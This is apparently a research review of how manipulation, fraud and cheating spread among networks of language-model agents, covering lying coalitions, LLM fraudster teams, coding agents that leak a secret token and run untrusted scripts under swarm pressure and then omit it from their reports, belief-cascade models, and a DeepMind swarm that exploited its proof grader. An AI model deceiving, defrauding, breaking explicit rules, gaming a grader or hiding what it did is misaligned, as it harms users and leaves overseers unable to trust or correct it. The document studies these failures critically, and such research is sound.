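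In most of these networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. The researchers attribute this to the number of agents making the claim, which suggests that the honest agents took repetition as confirmation. In a sparse network, belief could also rise because adding adversaries puts more honest agents in direct contact with one. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the number of adversaries fixed and varying how many of them each honest agent hears.

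The joint reward fell less than the spread of the belief would suggest. This is to be expected when the lie is about one agent, because the others can still meet without that agent. But the joint reward is a poor measure of what happened to the victim. A coalition that wants to keep a rival out of a decision succeeds if the other agents stop inviting the rival, even if every other meeting goes ahead.

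The adversaries did more damage to the joint reward when each told a lie about a different victim, but fewer agents believed them. Belief often stayed low in the fully connected and star networks, because any two agents were at most two links apart and honest agents could check a claim with their neighbors. A lone liar is easy to contradict when the colleague it claims is absent, or an agent that has just spoken to that colleague, is nearby. A coalition that wants to harm the whole group therefore faces a trade-off between having its members all tell the same lie, which more agents believe, and having them tell different lies, which do more damage when believed.

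### A team of fraudsters

Fraud combines misleading advice with false testimony. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them language-model agents. The users ran on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and had different ages and personalities. The fraudsters all ran on the model under test, and their instructions described them as members of a malicious group that should get as much money as possible out of the others.

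The fraudsters started with 140 prepared posts from a larger collection that covered 28 kinds of fraud, including bogus investments, prizes, jobs and charities. In a typical fraud, a post attracted the victim's attention, private messages built trust, and then the fraudster asked for money. The fraudsters were no more active than ordinary users and could only do what the platform allowed, such as posting, liking, commenting and sending messages. Their one advantage was that they could recognize one another's posts.

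The researchers measured the fraudsters' success in two ways. The conversation rate is the share of private conversations between a fraudster and an ordinary user that end in a successful fraud. The population rate is the share of ordinary users who have lost money by the end. If fraudsters hold 20 private conversations in a population of 100 ordinary users, and 8 different users pay in 10 of them, the conversation rate is 50% and the population rate is 8%.

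| Model running the fraudsters | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0% | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model in private, but DeepSeek-R1 had more than twice as many victims, probably because it reached many more targets. Reach matters as much as persuasion when a team wants to defraud a whole population. Llama's fraudsters never succeeded in a private conversation, so their few victims must have lost money because of something public, such as a post.

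Ren and colleagues found that more capable models generally defrauded more users, with exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeded in only 21% of its conversations. Refusals made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but even the most cautious of the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The victims were also copies of a single, fairly weak model, so the rates are weak evidence of how often people or stronger agents would pay.

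Ren and colleagues also ask whether fraudsters do more harm by collaborating than the same agents would do separately. The rates in the table don't show this, because every team of fraudsters could collaborate. The comparison that isolates coordination uses the same ten fraudsters, model and posts, but stops the fraudsters from negotiating in private or recognizing one another's posts. Any fall in the two rates is the amount that coordination had added.

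Coordination can help a coalition manipulate outsiders in several ways. In the researchers' illustration of a group strategy, fraudsters pose as regular users and comment on an accomplice's post. This is again false testimony, because a reader who sees three satisfied customers may not realize that all three work for the seller. Likes and comments may also lead the platform's recommendation system to show the post to more users. Members can share lessons too. In the same illustration, one warns the others not to make their intentions too obvious, in case the platform bans them.

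These methods should affect the population rate more than the conversation rate. An accomplice's comment may bring ten more users into private conversations without making any of them more likely to pay. A study that measured only the conversation rate could therefore miss most of what a team gains by working together.

### Help with a condition attached

A coalition can also get what it wants from an outsider by having something the outsider needs. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, tested this on coding agents. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes the experiment and quotes an interview that AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, gave to the technology site The Register.

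The coding agent had to repair a faulty pricing service and held a secret token that it was explicitly instructed not to share. It could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but they wanted the token and required the visitor to run a setup script before they would help. Running this untrusted script let strangers execute code on the agent's machine.

In 181 trials, the coding agent shared the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The instructions had already identified the token as secret, so the swarm didn't have to trick the agent about what it was giving away. De Lucena said the models gave up the token at the first opportunity.

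The gap is too large to be chance, but it has more than one possible cause. TechRadar doesn't describe what visitors to the ordinary forum were asked to do. If they were asked for nothing, the gap reflects both the offer of help in exchange for the token and pressure from a group. One agent with the solution and the same demand might have done nearly as well as 24. Running the test with 1, 5 and 24 agents making the same offer would show how much the size of the coalition matters.

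Coding agents were also more likely to run the script when they had more at stake. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% without the threat. The swarm played no part in the threat, so a user who pressures an agent to finish a job may make it more willing to accept a bad bargain from someone else.

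The averages combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks. If those 50 trials were among the 181, the other models shared the token in about 21% of their trials and ran the script in about 33%. TechRadar emphasizes that cheaper models leaked more, but the models also come from different developers, and differences in their training could explain the result instead.

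HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a news aggregator article that deserves less weight than a first-hand account, describes 49 runs in which the instructions didn't mention the forum. Agents still opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%. Three posted the token (6%) and five ran the script (10%). Those rates are lower than in the main test, but they suggest that a coalition doesn't always need someone to send victims to it, because an agent that is stuck may find the forum itself. The article also reports that content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the test has no complete score for either.

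Most agents didn't report what they had done unless asked. Only 8 of the 43 agents that shared the token and 15 of the 117 that ran the script told their users without prompting. When the researchers asked directly, all 43 admitted sharing the token and 109 of the 117 admitted running the script. (These counts are higher than the main trials could have produced, so they must include other runs.) The agents mostly left things out instead of lying. Omission helps a coalition nearly as much as lying would, because a user who doesn't know that the token has leaked won't replace it.

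### Instructed and spontaneous coalitions

In all these experiments, the researchers created the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues chose the colluders and gave them their goals. AE Studio set up a forum whose agents demanded the token. The fraudsters could choose their own strategy and decide whether to work with their teammates, but their instructions gave them a shared goal and placed them in a malicious group. By contrast, the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices on their own initiative.

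An experiment with an instructed coalition can measure the harm that is possible once a coalition exists, but not how often one forms. Suppose a coding agent runs the script in 24% of its visits to a hostile forum. If one forum in a hundred is hostile, and agents choose forums at random, the script runs in 0.24% of all visits. If half of all forums are hostile, it runs in 12%. AE Studio's test provides an estimate of the 24%, but not of the share of forums that are hostile.

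Multiplying the two numbers can also mislead if coalitions form mainly where they can do the most harm. A provisioner is a much more useful partner than another department, so agents looking for allies may approach it first. Spontaneous coalitions would then do more harm than an average over randomly chosen members suggests.

Members of an instructed coalition run little risk of betrayal because they all have the same instructions. Agents that form an alliance on their own have to find a partner, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. In Cooperate to Compete, such agents broke 30% of their agreements, so a spontaneous coalition may break up before it harms anyone.

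Agents instructed to collude may also do it badly, as the "collusion on paper" in the Jira task showed. If such a coalition does no harm, the reason may be its own incompetence rather than the outsiders' resistance. Results from instructed coalitions are therefore a rough guide to the possible harm, which could be greater than those results show.

Nobody instructed the outsiders to give in, though. The coding agent chose to break an explicit rule, and the scheduling agents chose to believe that a colleague was away. These choices would be equally informative if the coalition had formed by itself and had made the same offers and told the same lies. They are also relevant to deliberate attacks, because a criminal who sets up 24 agents can instruct all of them, and it makes no difference to the victim whether they would have formed a coalition unprompted.

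Wrongdoing can arise spontaneously in a group without a coalition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a swarm of agents at Google DeepMind that worked on mathematical problems and shared a bulletin board, direct messages and a library. After one agent discovered an exploit in the evaluation system, cheating emerged and other agents later challenged it, both without outside intervention. The library made the source file of each successful solution visible to everyone, so an exploit that passed the evaluation could reach the whole swarm without any two agents agreeing to cheat.

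## How does manipulation pass from one agent to the next?

A coalition's lie spreads further when the agents that accept it repeat it. Ju and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. They altered the knowledge of certain agents, which then spread false and even toxic claims through a community in conversation, although no prompt told them to. The altered agents kept their general abilities, so an ordinary performance test wouldn't have exposed them. The claims continued to influence harmless agents that stored their chat histories and consulted them later.

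How far a claim spreads depends on how new believers affect the agents that don't yet believe it. Three simple models describe this effect differently and can give very different forecasts for the same group.

### Branching

Suppose each converted agent converts R others on average. If R is 0.5, one source converts half an agent on average, that half converts a quarter, and so on. The total, including the source, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If R is 0.9, the same formula gives 10. If R is above 1, each generation of converts is larger than the one before, and the spread continues until few agents are left to convert.

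Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 converts in total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. R also depends on how many agents each convert messages. If an agent messages six colleagues and converts each with probability 0.15, R is 0.9. If it messages eight, R rises to 1.2, even though its messages are no more persuasive.

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. Suppose each convert persuades two others with probability 0.6 and otherwise persuades nobody, so that R is 1.2. A cascade dies out if its source persuades nobody, or if it persuades two agents and both of their cascades die out. The chance q of dying out therefore satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q², which gives q = 2/3. Two out of three cascades would die out, so a developer who tried the system only once or twice could easily miss the danger.

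### Thresholds

In the branching model, a message is equally persuasive whether it comes from the first believer or the fiftieth. Real agents may wait until enough others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978 by giving each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join before that member does.

Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with a threshold of 0 starts by itself. That is enough for the agent with a threshold of 1, the two of them are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 join. If the agent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still start, but no other agent would join.

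The average threshold is 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, so an observer who knew only the averages would have expected the same result from both. Forecasting this kind of cascade requires knowing how the thresholds are distributed, especially among the agents that are easiest to persuade.

### Averaging

Beliefs can also shift gradually. In a model Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, every opinion is a number, and each agent repeatedly updates its opinion to a weighted average of its neighbors' opinions and its own starting opinion. An agent's susceptibility, ψ, is the weight it gives its neighbors' opinions, and its starting opinion gets the remaining weight, 1 − ψ.

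Suppose one agent never moves from 1. Two others start at 0, and each divides its attention equally between the fixed agent and the other movable one. If both settle at x, then x = ψ(0.5 × 1 + 0.5x), so x = ψ/(2 − ψ).

| Susceptibility | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |

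The two movable agents also shift each other. At a susceptibility of 0.8, each would stop at 0.40 if its partner stayed at 0. Each moves another 0.27 because the fixed agent has shifted its partner too, so relay accounts for 40% of the total movement, even though neither movable agent has the goal of persuading anyone.

Each step in the table is smaller than the one before it. When a single agent holds a fixed position and the others all start from the same one, averaging can move the group a long way, but the movement slows down. With thresholds, the spread can speed up, because each agent that changes its position may lead several more to change theirs.

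### Fitting the averaging model to real agents

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents change their minds as Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts. Groups of agents answered multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. Each agent first answered alone. Then, in each of ten rounds, it read its neighbors' messages and reported a new probability for every option.

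The researchers used a version of the model with three parts:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t and s_i is its starting belief. The number γ_i measures how firmly the agent holds to that starting belief, α_i measures how much of its latest opinion it keeps, and w_ij is the share of its attention that goes to neighbor j. In the long run, these combine into the susceptibility used above:

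ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

If γ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, then ψ is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If γ is 0, then ψ is 1 for any α below 1. An agent that changes its mind slowly but has no lasting attachment to its first answer therefore ends up in the same place as one that changes its mind quickly.

The researchers chose the numbers in the equation afterwards to match the opinions that the agents had reported. The agents did not calculate any of this themselves. Across six models and both sets of questions, the fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in opinions. When the researchers fitted it only to the opinions up to round 7, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, was the hardest to predict.

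The second test is less demanding than it looks. According to Abedini and colleagues, opinions usually settle in under ten rounds, so a forecast that nobody changes after round 7 might also do well. Comparing the equation with that forecast would show how much the equation adds. The fit is still evidence about how opinions spread, because a smooth average would have described the agents badly if they had ignored one or two neighbors and then switched all at once when a third spoke up.

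### When one stubborn agent prevails

In the model, a single agent that never changes its opinion can win over an entire connected group if none of the others stay attached to their initial opinions. It doesn't need to be competent or well regarded. If the others give its opinion little weight, they take longer to adopt it, but they still do.

The result changes when the honest agents keep some attachment to their starting beliefs. The final average opinion is then a weighted mix of everyone's starting beliefs, and Abedini and colleagues say the attacker dominates when its own weight is above one half. In a star network, where one central agent talks to all the others and they talk only to it, a central attacker dominates if

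ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1))

where N is the number of agents. In a fully connected network, the attacker dominates if the share of attention it receives, w, satisfies

w > ((N − 2)/N) × (1 − ψ)/ψ

A third, longer formula applies to an attacker on the edge of a star. The middle column below gives the thresholds from the three formulas for six agents that divide their attention equally. The last column gives the attacks' success rates in the experiments.

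| Attacker's position among six agents | Susceptibility needed to dominate | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Center of a star | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.87 | 0.24 |

An attacker can dominate without moving the other agents far, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. In the earlier example with three agents, an attacker facing a susceptibility of 0.4 has a weight of one half, although it has moved each of the others only a quarter of the way toward its opinion. The attacker's position matters more as the group grows. If agents keep dividing their attention equally, an attacker's influence in a very large group falls almost to zero when the group is fully connected, but only to ψ when the attacker is at the center of a star, because the agents on the edge listen to no other agent.

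In the experiments, the attacker was given a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own belief and told to keep defending it. Using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, the researchers measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The ranking of positions matched the theory across the models, though some models were far more vulnerable than others. In one setting, the attacker's average success rate over all positions was 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.49 for Ministral 3 14B. Lowering the trust that other agents place in an unreliable agent reduced these rates in most cases.

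The highest figure in the table, 0.65, measures direct persuasion rather than cascades. It comes from the star network with the attacker at the center, where the honest agents hear only the attacker and so can't pass anything on to each other.

The lowest average success rate, 0.24, is the best evidence of relay. An attacker on the edge can speak only to the central agent, which is one of five honest agents. If the attacker converted the central agent on every question and no other agent changed its answer, the success rate would be 0.20. The measured rate is higher, so some of the other four must have changed their answers too, though they had heard only from the central agent. The central agent can't have given in every time, so relay probably accounts for more than the extra 0.04. A little of the change may also be chance, because agents can answer the same question differently from one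 run to the next.

### Measuring relay in a social network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) traces in more detail how persuasion passes from agent to agent. The researchers placed agents in five networks of 18 to 42 nodes, with links taken from real groups of Twitter users, and had them discuss 55 policy statements such as "The sale of new gas-powered vehicles should be banned by 2035." They used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One persuader argued for the statement in every run, and in half of the runs a second persuader argued against it. The researchers ran every combination twice, for a total of 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

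The other agents had no instructions to persuade anyone. They read a feed of up to ten posts with replies, and could then post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing. Agents saw what the accounts they followed had posted, and any other post had a 30% chance of entering their feed. All agents acted at the same time in each round, so a post took at least one round to pass through another agent.

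After every round, the researchers asked each of these agents for its view on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They averaged the options' values, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, weighted by the probability the model gave each option, instead of using only the option it chose. An agent evenly split between "somewhat agree" (5/6) and "strongly agree" (1) scores about 0.92. This belief probe can detect a shift too small to change the agent's answer.

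The simulation also logged the source of every post in a feed. Exposure was direct when an agent saw a persuader's own post, and relayed when the persuader's position arrived through another agent whose belief at the time was on the persuader's side. For each model, the researchers estimated how much an agent's belief changed at the next measurement for each additional exposure of either kind.

With two persuaders, agents moved towards whichever one they had directly seen more of, in all four models and all eleven topic areas. Each direct exposure was associated with a shift of only 0.0025 to 0.0069, but agents saw about 50 direct posts from each side. Over a whole run, the researchers estimated the total shift at 0.16 to 0.26 for the supporting persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 for the opposing one. One step on the seven-point scale is 0.17, so these totals are roughly one to two steps.

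Relaying the opposing persuader's position was associated with a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053, at most a third of a step. Relaying the supporting persuader's position had a reliable effect in the expected direction in only two of the four models, and that effect was even smaller.

### Do cascades drive the persuasion?

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these numbers support. If cascades drove persuasion, relay should account for much of the movement, but in most of the estimates the persuaders' own posts account for far more. The researchers describe relay as smaller but measurable.

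How much smaller depends on what else the calculation takes into account. The table shows the shift towards the opposing persuader for each exposure, in thousandths of the scale:

| Exposure and controls | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no controls | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Relayed, no controls | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Relayed, controlling for agent, round, network and topic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
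| Relayed, also controlling for previous belief | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Direct, also controlling for previous belief | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 6.2 |

In the third row, the effect of relay is no longer statistically significant. In the fourth, it is about as large as the effect of direct exposure for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Controlling for previous belief makes sense because an agent that has already moved most of the way has little room left to move, which can hide an effect. But the relay estimate varies too much, from almost zero to almost the size of the direct effect, to support a firm claim either way. The direct effect stays within about a factor of two throughout.

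These figures are all associations, because nobody assigned exposures at random. An agent that is already drifting towards one side may follow or repost the accounts that then fill its feed. The researchers could measure the effect of relay by removing reposts and quotations from the feeds of randomly chosen agents and comparing how far their beliefs move with how far the other agents' beliefs do.

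The definition of relay also covers more than a cascade. The agent passing on a message must currently agree with the persuader, but the persuader need not have changed that agent's mind. The researchers set each agent's starting belief by its position in the network, so many agents near a persuader agreed with it from the start. The paper reports that agents which later amplify a persuader have typically already shifted their beliefs a good deal, which suggests a real cascade. Separate estimates for agents that were persuaded and agents that had always agreed would show how much of the relay is a cascade.

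The runs with one persuader are harder to explain. Among the GPT-4o agents, 53.4% ended on the persuader's side after their beliefs moved at least 0.10 towards it. Yet neither direct nor relayed exposure was consistently associated with that movement, and no estimate was larger than 0.0009 per exposure.

One explanation is that the first few posts cause most of the change in belief. If an agent changes its mind after two posts and then sees 48 more, the number of posts it sees in a round will predict very little. Another is that agents drift towards some positions without any persuasion, which could be checked with runs that have no persuader. Drift can't explain everything, though. In a small side test, the researchers reversed the statement that the persuader defended, and the average change in belief among the GPT-4.1 agents went from +0.049 to −0.107, so the persuader's position clearly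 mattered to them. For GPT-4o it only fell from +0.056 to +0.008. This test shows that a lone persuader can steer a group, but not whether its influence passed through other agents.

In the most densely connected network, only 22% of GPT-4o agents moved towards a lone persuader, compared with 74% in the sparser ones. The researchers suggest that conversation among peers outweighed the persuader's influence. But nearly all the agents in that network had started somewhat or strongly in agreement, so many had little room to move further.

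The agents rarely mentioned that their views were changing. Only 0.18% of their messages contained an explicit reversal, and 12.4% softened a position. Someone who monitored the text alone would have missed most of the change. But a shift in a probability may matter little in practice if it never affects what an agent writes or does. The agents had no task beyond the discussion, so the study doesn't show whether those whose scores moved would also have made different decisions.

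These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to persuade or better at persuading each other. The persuaders were also arguing for policies, which is persuasion but not necessarily manipulation.

### What snowballing would look like

A growing number of believers doesn't by itself show snowballing, or even a cascade, because one agent could be doing all the persuading. Suppose that agent converts a tenth of the remaining holdouts in every round. In a group of 100, it gains 10 converts in the first round, 9 in the second and about 8 in the third, and has about 65 after ten rounds.

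In a snowball effect, the share of remaining holdouts that convert each round rises with the number already converted. With a single persistent persuader whose success rate is constant, that share stays the same, for example at 10%. If it rises from 10% when there are five converts to 25% when there are twenty, the converts may be adding to the pressure.

Two things can distort this test. The most persuadable agents usually convert first, so the conversion rate among the rest tends to fall, which can hide a snowball effect. A persuader may also become more effective with repetition, which can look like one. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the number of converts themselves. They could place 0, 2, 4 or 6 converts around otherwise identical holdouts, keep the persuader's messages the same, and compare how many holdouts convert in the next round.

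None of the results described so far passes this test. The calculation in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* assumes that every exposure of a given kind has the same effect, so it can't show whether a fifth relayed message is more persuasive than the first. The averaging model makes each neighbor's pull proportional to a fixed share of attention, which also rules out a tipping point.

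*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated elections with two candidates and 16 voters on a copy of a social media site. In some simulations, voters began demanding promises in "ink", apparently meaning signed policy documents, and "no ink, no vote" became a rallying cry. Bao reports that most messages eventually related to it, though nobody had planted the phrase. This is a good example of a habit spreading through a group without instruction, but it doesn't show that the habit passed from one voter to the next. All the voters read the same feed, so a few very active voters could have spread the phrase to everyone. The voters also kept diaries that could remind them of their own earlier demands. A first step would be to count how many new voters took up the phrase each hour and compare this with how many were already using it. The same problem arises with the cheating in Google DeepMind's mathematics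 swarm, where a shared library could expose every agent at once.

### Evidence that agents respond to numbers

Two experiments come closer because the researchers set the number of believers themselves. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave an agent a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. They measured the probability that the agent would adopt the claim for every number from 0 to 10.

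The probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few endorsements, rising steeply and then levelling off. Later endorsements can therefore add more than the first. If each endorsement instead had an independent 20% chance of success, one would convert 20% of agents, two would convert 36% and three would convert 49%, so each would add less than the one before.

The number of endorsements at which adoption rises steeply depends on who is endorsing. A plausible claim needed three expert peers to reach a 50% chance of adoption, but more than nine unreliable ones. A manipulator that passes as an expert could therefore replace several accomplices. The agent's own instructions mattered just as much. Agents whose instructions described them as credulous adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while those described as hardened skeptics never adopted any.

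The researchers then put 30 agents in a network and let each one respond to its neighbors. With borderline claims, identical starting conditions sometimes led almost every agent to believe the claim and sometimes almost none. When an agent's neighbors were mostly neighbors of each other, the claim reached 67% of the group on average, compared with 43% when the links were random. In the branching model, such clusters slow the spread because agents that believe the claim send messages to others that already believe it. In a threshold model, where an agent needs several endorsements before it believes a claim, clusters help the spread because an unconvinced agent hears from several believers at once. The result therefore supports the threshold model over simple branching.

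Once the group had agreed, the belief was also hard to dislodge. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers until the claim took over, then removed them all, but the other agents kept believing it. The gap between what it took to establish a belief and what it took to maintain it was widest for implausible claims. However, the agents in this test had only each other's views to go on. An agent that could look up the temperature the next day might change its mind quickly.

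Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured a similar response with social media posts on migration, policing and gun rights. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, and asked whether it would share it too. They asked this 200 times for each combination of numbers.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the proportion of its contacts that shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post joined them at most 1% of the time. One that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it, the same proportion, joined them between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Sharing became more likely than not at around 6 contacts out of 20, but at around 12 to 18 out of 152. Averaging these responses over all agents gave wrong forecasts, much as the average threshold does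 in Granovetter's crowd.

In networks of 1,000 agents with five contacts each on average, these responses produced clear tipping points. A post needed between 6% and 21% of agents to share it at the start before it reached at least half the group. In a sparser network, with two contacts on average, three of the posts had no sharp tipping point. The fourth, which defended the right to own a gun, jumped from 1.6% of agents to about 73%. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after only one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. One agent sharing the post was therefore often enough to get a contact to share it, so it could spread widely even where most agents hear from only one or two others.

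These experiments are the strongest evidence for snowballing, because only the number of converts varied, and a holdout's chance of converting rose with it. But they used small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far less capable than the agents that companies deploy. Baumann and Starnini also told their agents to maximize engagement, which gave them a reason to share popular posts whether or not they believed them. In both experiments, the agents learned how many others had joined but didn't read any arguments from them. A more capable agent might check whether ten endorsements were independent or all came from one rumor. Running the same test on current models, with real messages from converted agents, would show whether it does.

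### Claims and methods

Most of this evidence is about the spread of claims. For manipulation itself to spread, converts would also have to start manipulating others.

Shared persuasive techniques are weak evidence that manipulation passes from one agent to the next, because the techniques are common in any argument and are not deceptive in themselves. By the second or third round of the policy discussions, 94% of the messages from ordinary agents used at least one technique that a persuader had already used, such as appealing to commitment or to what others think. But about 75% of the persuaders' own messages in the published breakdown appealed to commitment and about half to what others think, so two agents that had never met would often use the same ones.

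A better test would compare two groups that hear the same false claim. In one, the source uses invented evidence and false authority. In the other, the source sincerely believes the claim and gives its honest reasons. The researchers would then check whether converts in the first group invent more evidence than those in the second when they pass the claim on. If converts in the two groups argued equally honestly, manipulation would have spread the belief without producing new manipulators.

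## What has happened when bad behaviour spread through large groups?

Two reports from August and September 2026 describe bad behaviour spreading through large groups of agents. In Google DeepMind's mathematics swarm, agents copied a way of cheating from one another. At OpenAI, agents that should have worked alone built a message board and attacked another company together. Nobody had planned either case as a test of how behaviour spreads, so no researcher controlled which agents saw what. Both cases are therefore closer to real use than most experiments, but harder to interpret.

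### False proofs in a shared library

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a large group of agents collaborates in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 71 conjectures to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to be proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Some conjectures were easy exercises and others were open problems. According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents had the same weights and core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona.

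Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the swarm's shared library and closed that problem to the other agents. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that a false proof would earn no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the swarm genuinely solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found a way to make the grader accept a proof that proved nothing. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm falsely "solved" the other 34. Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents behaved:

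| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working and never noticed |

Agents used the exploit to finish the list in 27 minutes, but that time doesn't measure how quickly cheating spread. Finishing took one false proof every 48 seconds, and a few agents could have kept that up without recruiting others. The share of agents that cheated is a better measure of the spread. It was 14% overall, but most of the swarm never knew there was an exploit. Among the 38% that did know, 37% cheated and the rest resisted. If the unaware agents had found out and reacted in the same proportions, about 37 of the 100 agents would have cheated. This is a rough guess, because agents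 that study the library closely may differ from those that don't.

The exploit spread mainly through the library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents searched the library for good techniques, found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and wrote the method into their own reference files. Other agents could therefore learn from every cheat, whether or not the agent responsible chose to share its method. Later, agents also shared the exploit in messages.

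It is harder to say whether this was a cascade, because every agent that cheated may have learned from prover-theta's own proofs rather than from the copies. The false proofs were all in the same library, so an agent could have used any of them. Researchers could trace which agent copied which by comparing the proofs in detail, since an agent that copies a proof will often copy its quirks.

### Why the converts gave in

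The five converts are the best evidence that contact with other agents changed an agent's behavior. They had the same weights as the rest of the swarm and were reluctant to cheat before they did.

Some agents decided that the rule would not be enforced. Prover-mu had feared losing credit, but after the grader accepted its peers' false proofs, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others reacted to the competition. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so an honest agent could work on one for a long time and then lose it to a false proof that took far less effort. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats with honest mathematics, but changed tactics after losing problems this way. Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma, then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

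The agents that copied the exploit were not deceived. They correctly believed that cheating went unpunished, and they needed no persuasion because they could see it succeed. The false proofs may well have fooled agents that took them for real mathematics, but an agent had to recognise that a proof was false before it could copy the trick. The exploit therefore spread among agents that understood it, whereas manipulation usually works on agents that don't understand what is happening to them.

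The converts' reasons also point to two causes. Some agents had learned from their peers that the warning was a bluff, and some were under pressure from the contest's rules because they kept losing problems. Paglieri and colleagues could separate the two causes by leaving each problem open after the first accepted proof. Agents would still see that cheating worked, but they would no longer lose anything by staying honest. If agents then stopped converting, that would show that competition had caused the conversions.

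### Why the objections changed nothing

Agents that resisted the exploit used the same channels that had spread it. Prover-beta checked the library, realized that the proofs were false, and told three peers in private messages that they had all been swindled. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test, declined to use it, posted a warning on the public board, reported the bug and quit. Others boycotted the task, suggested fixes for the grader, or asked the organizers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. The Next Web notes that honest agents could discover the fraud only because the library was open to everyone.

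More agents resisted than cheated, but none of their protests stopped the false proofs. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that they believed reached the organizers, but nobody read it during the run. The agents also had no way to remove a false proof from the library or penalize the agent that had submitted it. The researchers call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", as quoted by tbreak.

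Cheats had other advantages. They needed only the grader's approval, which they got at once, while a whistleblower needed someone with the power to act. By the time a whistleblower had checked the library, many of the problems were already closed. Agents that boycotted the task or quit also left fewer honest agents competing for the remaining problems. Some agents both cheated and reported the flaw. Clark lists two converts among those that reported it and proposed repairs.

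It is less clear whether resistance spread from agent to agent. An agent that objected after reading prover-beta's message had learned of the fraud from a peer. But an agent that found the false proofs by itself and objected was honest without a peer's influence, so counting it as evidence of spread would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to assume that every agent that cheated had been persuaded by another.

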